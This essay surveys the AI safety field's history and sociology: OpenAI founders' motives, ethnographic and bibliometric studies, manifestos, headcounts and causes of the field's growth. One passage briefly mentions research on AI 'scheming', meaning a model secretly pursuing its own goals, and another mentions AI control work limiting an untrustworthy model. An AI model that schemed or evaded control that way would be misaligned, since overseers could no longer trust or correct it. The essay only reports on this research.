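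The founders' fear of AGI also looks sincere. In notes of a private call in September 2017, Sutskever suggests that the company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", which combines existential risk with Yudkowsky's old name for the field. Brockman wrote in an email of January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." There is much less evidence that this fear changed what they did. One possible example is OpenAI's decision to drop a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan, but Musk had also rejected it as bad for the company's credibility.

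Musk's wish for control and his fear of somebody else having it are equally well documented. In 2016 he wrote that he and the others created OpenAI so that AI would not be "controlled by any one company or person". Because the founders' plan made safety depend on who was in charge, each of them could see a fight over control as a fight over safety, and may sincerely have done so.

Money as a motive can mean either OpenAI's need for capital or its founders' desire for personal gain. The need for capital is beyond dispute, since Musk himself told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". The documents also show that Brockman hoped to become rich, and that he and Sutskever had let the prospect of a financial return affect their judgement. They contain less about Altman, who told Musk in 2022 that he had never owned any of the company.

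No document published so far shows that the founders planned in 2015 to use a nonprofit as a disguise and convert it later. The documents also do not support the picture of Musk as the nonprofit's faithful defender, since he had a for-profit company registered in 2017 and then tried to attach OpenAI to Tesla. There is better evidence for the narrower charge that, in the winter of 2017 to 2018, Brockman was less attached to the nonprofit than he let Musk believe. That evidence comes from Brockman's own writing, and the verdict did not settle the charge.

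## Ethnography and other social research on the community

Sociologists and anthropologists study how ordinary students come to work on AI safety, whom they believe once they are there, and what convinces their colleagues that a result is sound. They do this by watching people at work, interviewing them and reading what they write for one another. The emails in *Musk v. Altman*, which come from a few rich and powerful people in the middle of a quarrel, do not show these things.

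### Epistemic cultures and communities

The central idea, epistemic cultures, comes from Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who did fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory. Kruse and Silvast quote her definition, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge", in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, where "alignment" has nothing to do with AI. Knorr Cetina was interested in the "machineries" behind discoveries, meaning a field's instruments, methods and habits, more than in particular discoveries. The physicists she studied spent much of their time working out their detectors' errors, while the biologists usually responded to a failed experiment by changing something and trying again. Either group would have produced different knowledge with different machinery.

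An epistemic community is a group of people who share values and methods. Political scientists study such groups mainly because governments listen to them. The term is neutral. In ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, a researcher sympathetic to fears about superintelligence uses the theory to work out when policymakers should defer to people who hold those fears.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who died in 1997, worked among AI researchers and studied the builders of expert systems, programs that followed rules engineers had collected from human specialists. She found that the engineers tended not to count meetings and conversations as real work, and that they also left the social side of expertise out of their programs. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) begins with her criticism and treats it as still current. Forsythe wanted to know what people are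 doing when they say they are doing AI. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the best-known study of the AI safety community, calls that "still the most relevant question".

### Ahmed and colleagues' four sites

Ahmed had studied China's social credit system. She recalled in a podcast by Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had noticed a tightly knit group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving that group large sums through a charity called the Future Fund. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know what effect the money would have.

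*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge strengthen each other. The paper studies this process in web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

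They introduce the idea with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to make a career of reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her choices is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

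Forecasts and prizes could also hold a community together, though less obviously. A forecast puts a date or a probability on something like human-level AI, which gives people a reason to change careers now. A prize pays outsiders to work on a question that insiders chose, and they learn from the judging what insiders consider a good answer. In September 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. The fund had set the question, as one would expect from Ahmed and colleagues' account, but the largest prizes were for showing that the fund was badly wrong, which would be odd for a closed group.

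Readers can check much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe, because the forum threads, career guides and contest rules are public. The claims that these practices form a single culture, and that the culture sustains itself through them, are inferences. So is the claim that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure their "continued input" into debates about AI. The jobs are easy to document, but someone can work closely with a minister without influencing the minister's views.

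Some of what Ahmed told Hendrix is harder to check. She said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest keeping quiet about a project's links to effective altruism. She described professors who accepted Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching without looking into the ideas behind it. She had also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise and told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. These observations are useful, but they don't show how common any of this was. The study also defines the community by its shared values, and people who join for the company but doubt some of the ideas fit that definition poorly.

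Ahmed and colleagues call their work an initial landscape of the culture, and say that they do not explore AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth. This limit is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves them without a comparison. AI ethics has its own conferences, donors and favourite authors. Until someone studies both communities in the same way, nobody can say which is more closed, or whose members' beliefs depend more on the people around them.

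The paper appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on the TESCREAL bundle. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were having trouble getting published elsewhere, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called this a "supportive peer review process" and said that earlier reviewers had often complained that the papers were too negative about the computing community. He may be right, since established journals and conferences do reject good work for bad reasons. AI safety researchers give much the same explanation for publishing on LessWrong.

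The study got little response on LessWrong itself. A user posted the abstract and introduction, which drew three comments. One reader "had trouble finding the actual main takeaway", the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the remaining comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed whether the study was right, which could be a sign of insularity or just of a difficult introduction.

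*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more substantial picture of the culture from inside. Ahmed and colleagues stress how deliberately the community builds itself up, whereas the post argues that the community admires "lone genius" research and gives too little credit to people who start organisations and bring others together. Both could be true if a few organisations do most of the recruiting while researchers get most of the admiration.

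### Three manifestos

Other researchers study what a community hopes for and fears. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a desirable future that a group believes in, publicly promotes and expects science and technology to make possible. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the imaginaries of people who fear extinction from AI, accelerationists who want to build it as fast as possible, and critical scholars who study its present harms. They chose these groups because each assesses the risk from AI differently.

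They then took one text from each group, looking for prominent organisations that had published something like a manifesto. They used *The Problem* (2025) by MIRI and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of DAIR, Gebru's institute. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents them. Oldenburg and Papyshev put the same four sets of questions to each text:

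| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Technology brings ever-growing abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and the labs are not serious enough about it | Builders and markets drive progress, and regulators obstruct it | Communities share in designing research and get paid for it |
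| Role of science and technology | AI takes over discovery and leaves people behind | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political and should follow people's needs |
| Determinism or human agency | Disaster is almost certain without a global "off switch" | Prosperity follows if governments keep out of the way | AI deepens inequality unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. They recommend a pragmatic approach that judges policies by their results.

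They are right to apply the same test to critics of AI safety and the people those critics target, which hardly anyone else has done. But an outcome that is "fixed unless" something changes is not fixed in the usual sense. A doctor who tells a patient he will die young unless he gives up smoking is not a determinist, and MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought the outcome was settled.

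One text is also weak evidence about a whole group. MIRI in particular does not represent AI safety well, since many of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* criticised it. The three texts also have different purposes. DAIR's is largely a code of conduct for how researchers should treat the people they work with, while MIRI's is a warning, so some of the contrast between them comes from this difference in purpose.

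Oldenburg and Papyshev also find similar assumptions in government policy. The American executive order of 2023, for example, used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which treats models that take more computing power to train as more dangerous. They say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and leave that question to future studies with interviews. Their caution is sensible, because the drafters of a regulation that resembles a manifesto may have read the manifesto or reached the same ideas independently.

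### Fieldwork

Someone who spent a year or two among AI safety researchers could answer questions that can't be settled from forum posts or manifestos. Several anthropologists are doing related fieldwork. Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student at Yale, is writing an ethnography of AI researchers and engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kaplan used to work for an AI start-up and planned an internship at Microsoft Research for the summer of 2026. Someone with that background can follow technical conversations and probably gets invited to more of them, but may find it harder to notice what is strange about them.

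UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute's *Putting Rational Compassion* describes Sarah Paust's doctoral project on how people become effective altruists in the United States and the Netherlands. The Dutch half is especially valuable because it can help separate what is characteristic of effective altruism from what is characteristic of California. The project draws on the anthropology of conversion, philanthropy and morality, and its description already calls the movement's vision "techno-utopian". This framing is a concern because a researcher looking for converts will probably find some, and may overlook people who joined because an argument persuaded them.

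The closest thing to Knorr Cetina's laboratory studies is Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights*, from Lund University in Sweden. Engdahl followed scientists who build machine-learning models and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Much of their daily work was joining components into a system that nobody fully understood and that they had to interpret together. Creating a benchmark also took a lot of barely visible effort to keep people cooperating. These scientists did not work on AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a safety team at a frontier lab, so outsiders know little about how such a team decides, day to day, that a model is safe enough. Princeton CITP lists a second project by Ahmed and her colleagues, on the working practices of alignment researchers, which could help.

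In the largest recent study, *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers at Toronto and McGill surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects. Technical researchers tended to value such research less than their colleagues did, and they worked with other disciplines less often. But many of the technical interviewees criticised the habit of reducing complicated harms to a single score. The researchers found most of their respondents through a conference that attracts both camps, which is a strength. However, about 71 per cent of the respondents worked in universities and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the results mainly describe academics.

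Writers without academic posts have sometimes got closer to the labs. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", goes to parties and conferences with people who work in AI and interviews them off the record. In an interview that Qureshi introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sun recalls a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than people do. Musk attributes a similar opinion to Page. Sun doesn't think most lab staff hold this view. Her account makes it more credible that someone in the industry does, but the man spoke off the record, so a historian can't find out who he was or how much influence he had.

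### Access, sides and dates

Companies are the hardest places to study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked researchers' papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A company that does this is unlikely to let an anthropologist observe its staff and publish freely. Small nonprofits have less to hide from competitors. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group of lawyers with roots in effective altruism, let an ethnographer study it in depth.

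Even people who agree to talk may hold back. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of anonymous stories from the Berkeley community, has separate categories for self-censorship in social life and at work, and its compiler found that the two often overlapped. An interviewee whose friends, landlord and employer all belong to one small circle could suffer for speaking honestly. The compiler didn't know how representative the stories were and asked readers to answer a poll.

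Researchers' own opinions also affect whether readers trust their work. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and should work on more tractable problems. Burrell placed herself in the AI ethics community. Their findings may have led them to these opinions, but a reader who disagrees with them will wonder what they overlooked. Readers critical of the AI safety community may likewise distrust work by insiders. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, provided the raw material for a cult by seeming to promise readers a place in a small elite that would shape the future. They might not have said this to a hostile outsider, but the magazine has ties to effective altruism, so a sceptic may doubt its further finding that Yudkowsky had little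 interest in running a cult. A joint study by one researcher from each camp would convince more people than another study by either side.

Nearly all of this work concerns Americans and Europeans. North America and Europe account for 91 per cent of the respondents to *Studying People to Study AI*. Papyshev works in Hong Kong and Oldenburg in Copenhagen, but the three manifestos they study are all American. Ahmed, who has done fieldwork in Beijing, told Hendrix that researchers still rarely ask how non-Western societies approach AI. There seems to be no published ethnography of AI safety researchers in China or India, where people may have come to the subject by routes other than LessWrong or effective altruism. If they did, studying them would be a good way to test how much the ideas depend on that subculture.

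Fieldwork also goes out of date quickly. When Ahmed's team began, she asked her colleagues why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Instead, the community kept growing after its new donor went bankrupt. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A description of the people who joined in 2022 may not fit those who joined in 2026. This is a bigger problem for policymakers than for historians, who can use the study as evidence of its own time, and Ahmed called it "almost like writing a contemporary history of this moment".

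### Is the community insular?

The fullest case that AI safety is insular comes from an article in Transformer, a publication within the field. The article discloses that Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It describes researchers who share donors, offices, houses and sometimes partners, and who post their results on forums where the other readers mostly share their assumptions. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods.

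Several researchers defended these habits to Transformer. Alex Altair, who had been hiring for a small research team, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Transformer's reporter adds that peer review in computer science is in a bad state, and that some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

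The complaint about speed justifies posting a paper online at once, but not never submitting it anywhere. Other machine learning researchers are in as much of a hurry, and they usually do both. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who works on safety, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," which comes close to admitting the charge of insularity.

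It is harder to show that insularity has made the research worse. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) warns that the community could become a monoculture. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. None mentioned any of these, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie did the coding alone and presents it as a pilot for a larger study. With so few papers, the true share that mention such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie did not apply the same test to ordinary machine learning papers, in which independent replication may be just as rare.

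Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a more specific criticism in 2025, comparing research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted so badly for the animals to talk that they read too much into their behaviour. People who already expect AI to deceive them could make the same mistake. The comparison points to a likely bias, but a sceptic would still have to find the error in each experiment.

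In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024), a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, rejects the charge that the community is insular. Frazier argues that its members come from many countries and professions, and that some of them would lose money if governments restricted AI. But Frazier also counts people who never called themselves members, such as journalists and biologists who have voiced similar worries, and almost any group would look diverse if it included everyone who agreed with it. Frazier also cites effective altruism's chapters around the world, which show that the movement has spread, but not that its members' opinions have become more varied.

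The disagreement inside the field is a better reply. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, some respondents named insularity among the field's mistakes. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* attacks effective altruists' habit of deferring to one another and their opinion of peer review. Its author does technical safety research and puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* discusses newcomers who come away from an introduction to the subject believing the conclusion but confused by the arguments. The community is not suppressing these complaints, since it publishes them, but most of the people who read them on the Effective Altruism Forum are already members.

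For anyone weighing expert opinion, the most important part of the charge is that some newcomers accept a conclusion they can't defend, because a poll would count them as independent judges of the evidence. Finding out who persuaded whom requires interviews, since co-authorship records only show who works together.

A reader can overcount the community's critics in the same way. *Whose Safety?* cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues just before calling the community "dynamic, yet insular", and Wang relies on the same study to describe the community's culture. Frazier also quotes the study, but as evidence of the community's reach, and concludes that nobody can easily dismiss the community as insular.

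## Counting papers and people

Bibliometrics studies a field by counting its papers, authors, citations and collaborations. These counts can show how many AI safety researchers there are and how often they write papers with outsiders. Interviews and fieldwork can't show this, though they can show how the researchers work.

A bibliometric study usually starts with a list of search terms, or with a few well-known "seed" papers whose references lead to others. The researcher collects every paper that matches, removes those that don't belong, and sorts the rest into categories. The hard part is deciding which papers belong. Once they are sorted, the researcher can easily count them or draw a network in which a line joins any two people who have written a paper together.

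### Four rules and four founders

Seven works show how much the decision matters. In 1994 the American computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop a software agent from deleting files its user needs when told to free up disk space. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, Bostrom described his paperclip-making superintelligence in 2003, and Omohundro argued in 2008 that most AIs would tend to acquire resources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, and the paper by Christiano and others on learning from people's choices came out in 2017. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

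| Rule for inclusion | Works | Start | Apparent founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to reduce any harm from AI | 7 | 1994 | Weld and Etzioni |
| Concerns catastrophe from advanced AI | 3 | 2001 | Yudkowsky |
| Concerns catastrophe and appeared in an academic volume | 2 | 2003 | Bostrom |
| Has "AI safety" in the title | 1 | 2016 | Amodei and colleagues |

Adding Good's 1965 paper to the set would make him the founder under the first three rules, so the result also depends on which papers the researcher collected.

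In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the first rule. They think a good definition should both explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help to reduce harm. Most technical safety work studies existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained them. A definition based on catastrophe would exclude much of this work, and one based on the methods of safety engineering would exclude theoretical arguments such as Bostrom's. They also expect a field that ranks every project by the harm it would prevent to reduce harm more than fields that rule some projects out in advance.

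That comparison is a little unfair, because calling research on bias "AI safety" doesn't make anyone rank projects by merit, and two separate fields could each rank their own projects that way. The argument is also about what the definition should be, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves document how often researchers and organisations use the narrow one in practice. A historian who applies the broad definition to 2005 will include many people who would not have said they worked in AI safety.

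### A search for "robust"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also favour a broad field, and support their case with a count. They finished searching Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic publications, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI, a word such as "safe" or "robust", and a common word such as "model" or "data". They found 2,666 papers this way, and another 117 by starting from eleven influential papers. They then read the titles and abstracts, and finally the full texts, to remove papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

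Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier less accurate. Other groups cover poor monitoring, systems built to the wrong requirements, weak control, learning agents that try dangerous actions, attacks with inputs designed to fool a model, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, though they say it still deserves study.

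This is true of the papers they collected, but their search made it likely. Statisticians routinely call a method "robust" if it tolerates noise and outliers, so a search for that word will find papers on those topics. The search did not include "existential" or "catastrophic", and the databases leave out the forums and most of the preprints where people wrote about those risks.

One of the seed papers, published by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, explains how to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed the idea for teaching skills to machines and for studying natural behaviour, and alignment researchers later made much use of it. When a count includes such papers, part of the field's early growth is older research that was relabelled later.

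### Safety and ethics as a network

Roytburg and Miller used a network to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list. By this method, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics, and only 609 were mixed. They scored each author based on the scores of that author's papers.

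Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, which they calculate as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. They put it at 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for links that involve a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for links that involve an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because links between the camps count once in the overall figure but lower the figure for each camp. Suppose, for example, that of 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. All three percentages then follow if the 169 mixed links are included in both camps' totals. If people chose co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would still join people from the same camp, so 83 per cent appears to show a wide gap.

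It is probably narrower than that. Just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages fit together if every link joins people from one camp or the other, so the calculation apparently left these mixed authors out or assigned each to a side. An author's label also comes from the words in papers that he or she co-wrote, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people's labels more alike, whatever they think about AI. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this also removes the automatic resemblance, so it can't show how much of the 83 per cent comes from that resemblance.

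Roytburg and Miller also found that few authors connect the camps. The best-connected 1 per cent, a few dozen people at most, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. But most networks have hubs, and in the randomised networks the same 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1 per cent's share fell to zero once they removed 100 well-connected authors, but it also fell to zero in the randomised networks.

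A less dramatic result is better evidence of separation. Co-authorship chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were shuffled. The two camps seem further apart than they would be by chance, but they are not cut off from each other. Co-authorship data also don't show whether people in one camp read the other's work.

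### How fast has the literature grown?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, has produced by far the largest count of papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, more than a hundred times as many as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed. ETO counts research on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Georgetown staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules to reproduce their labels, kept the rules that were correct for at least 74 per cent of the papers they flagged, and used them to train a classifier to sort the rest.

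This definition includes bias and explainability but normally excludes research agendas, so a strict reader might leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also produces unexpected rankings. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies, with 93 articles, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

Revisions to a dataset can also be mistaken for changes in the research it covers. ETO credited American organisations with 30 per cent of the articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. For 2019 to 2024 it credits them with 21 per cent, or 11,829. The second period replaces 2018 with 2024, when more articles were published, so the American total should have risen. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations, which probably explains much of the drop.

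Any rise in the number of safety papers is hard to interpret because machine learning as a whole has also grown. By ETO's count, the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

The share has risen much more at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A tracking project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on titles and abstracts, and identified 2,328 as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 per cent of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 per cent), with one of that year's conferences still to come. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, the growth of the conferences would have raised the number to only about 40 in 2026.

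These results are largely compatible. ETO's broad definition includes work on robustness that was already popular in 2018, and its estimate ends just before the steepest rise at the conferences, from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024. The conference figures may exaggerate the growth somewhat, because a classifier built around today's topics could miss older papers that use different vocabulary, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall trend.

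The same project looked for links to organisations and donors that specialise in AI safety. It found them for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could obtain. So most of the new papers seem to come from outside the close-knit community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

### Work that never becomes a paper

Counts of conference papers understate the amount of work on some subjects. Only nine of the 2,328 papers deal with AI control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, although the nonprofit Redwood Research has about ten people working on it. Such counts also exclude results that researchers post only on forums, and MIRI would barely appear in a count of conference papers from the 2000s.

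The companies' unpublished work is a larger gap. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model classify the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and warned at the start that the resulting number might have little to do with the question people care about. Safety's share had clearly fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. Another objected that the companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, nobody outside the companies can work out what fraction of their research is about safety.

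### Counting people

A headcount can include people who publish nothing, but it requires even more guesswork. People in the field estimated that there were about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 and about 50 in 2020. In 2022 Stephen McAleese, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed organisations and estimated the size of each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn, its publications and questions to its staff. He counted only work on existential risk and arrived at a total of about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other work.

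Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also arrived at about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Hilton, who worked for the career advisers 80,000 Hours, estimated the number of technical researchers in three ways: 196 from a database of people in the field, 580 from an estimate that included a share of academic computer science, and 267 from McAleese's list. The geometric mean of the three, which gives less weight to the highest figure than an ordinary average, is about 310. The same calculation for strategy and governance gives about 107. The 80,000 Hours website had previously given a total of 300. Hilton explained that the change to 400 reflected a better estimate and did not mean that the field had grown by a third, so the two totals are not evidence of growth.

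McAleese's 2025 update found about 1,100 people, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. It lists 70 technical organisations and 45 others. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and Google's Gemini, visited their websites, and made what he called an intuitive guess about each.

Part of the increase since 2022 comes from including more organisations. About 120 of the people in non-technical work were at organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from the earlier count. These include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study AI's present effects on society. Other errors make the count too low. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley said that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many academics who work on safety don't belong to any organisation with "safety" in its description.

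The figures for past years are much less reliable. McAleese assumed in 2025 that each organisation had always been its present size. This put 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year its three founders started it, and ten technical researchers at FHI from 2005, although FHI hired its first in 2011. The assumption makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. Under the 2025 method, technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year. Under the 2022 method, which assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, they grew by 28 per cent.

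Estimates differ most for the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson reportedly counted about 373 people at four companies, about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese had listed only 25 at OpenAI, and 105 at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. OpenAI may have hired more people in the six months between the two counts, but the eightfold difference more likely comes from different definitions of a safety employee. Someone who stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm works on safety by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but not by the one McAleese used in 2022.

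Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in AI safety during the year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. If even a quarter of them find jobs in the field, his figure is already badly out of date.

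## Ideas, money or better AI: explaining the field's growth

AI safety had about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017, and by 2025 more than a thousand people worked in the field. Burden and colleagues think the arguments helped, and that publicity for *Superintelligence* may have attracted able people. Several reporters in Washington put more weight on a few rich donors who paid for research posts, fellowships and policy work. Selman, looking back on the sceptical panel of 2009, thought AI researchers had started to worry mainly because AI had improved.

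If arguments caused the field's growth, it should have followed important books and papers, in any country where people read them. Newcomers should have worked on the problems in those books, such as how to give a superintelligence the right goals. If donors caused it, growth should have followed their grants, stopped when the grants stopped, and clustered in the cities and offices where they spent money. If better AI caused it, concern should have jumped after impressive new systems appeared, even in places the donors never reached and among researchers who had already heard the arguments without being persuaded, and newcomers should mostly have run experiments on existing models.

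| Period | Arguments | Money | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013 | Yudkowsky's early papers | Small gifts, mainly from Thiel and Tallinn | Deep learning takes off in 2012 |
| 2014–2016 | *Superintelligence*; the 2015 open letter | Musk's $10 million; Open Philanthropy's first AI grants | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a Go champion |
| 2017–2021 | Russell's *Human Compatible* | About $9 million for the whole field in 2017; about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019 | GPT-3 |
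| 2022 | The Future Fund's essay contest | The Future Fund opens in February and collapses in November | ChatGPT, on 30 November |
| 2023 | The extinction statement; the Bletchley summit | £100 million from the British government | GPT-4 |
| 2024–2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Coefficient Giving's commitments rise about sixfold | AI agents that write software |

From 2014 onwards, every period saw new ideas, new money and better AI, so the order of events does little to show which of them caused the field's growth. Cases in which one of the three was missing are more useful.

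### How a sceptic became the largest donor

For decades there was little besides arguments. Michie's Serbelloni meeting had no follow-up, and the 2009 panel was mostly unconvinced. Arguments alone seem not to have been enough to start a field, even when they reached the right people.

The best record of how they began to work comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls hearing MIRI's case in 2007. He found it fascinating, but hardly any qualified expert endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments. A report by Open Philanthropy lists conversations in 2011 with the Singularity Institute and with Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors. In 2012 Karnofsky published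 a long critique of the institute. His main objection was that an advanced AI might be a "tool" that gives people information rather than an "agent" that pursues its own goals.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues mostly ignored AI safety without any particular reason to dismiss it. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the critics' objections seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015, which produced the open letter, convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

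The argument barely changed between 2007 and 2014, but people responded to it differently. Karnofsky was persuaded largely by other people's reactions, and deep learning may be part of the reason those reactions changed. He also cites deep learning directly, because the new methods made agents look easier to build than he had thought. His 2012 critique is still online and confirms that he began as a critic, which is useful evidence because donors like to present their giving as the result of careful thought. His foundation made its first AI grants about eight years after he heard the argument, so in this case the ideas came before the money.

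### What the donors paid for

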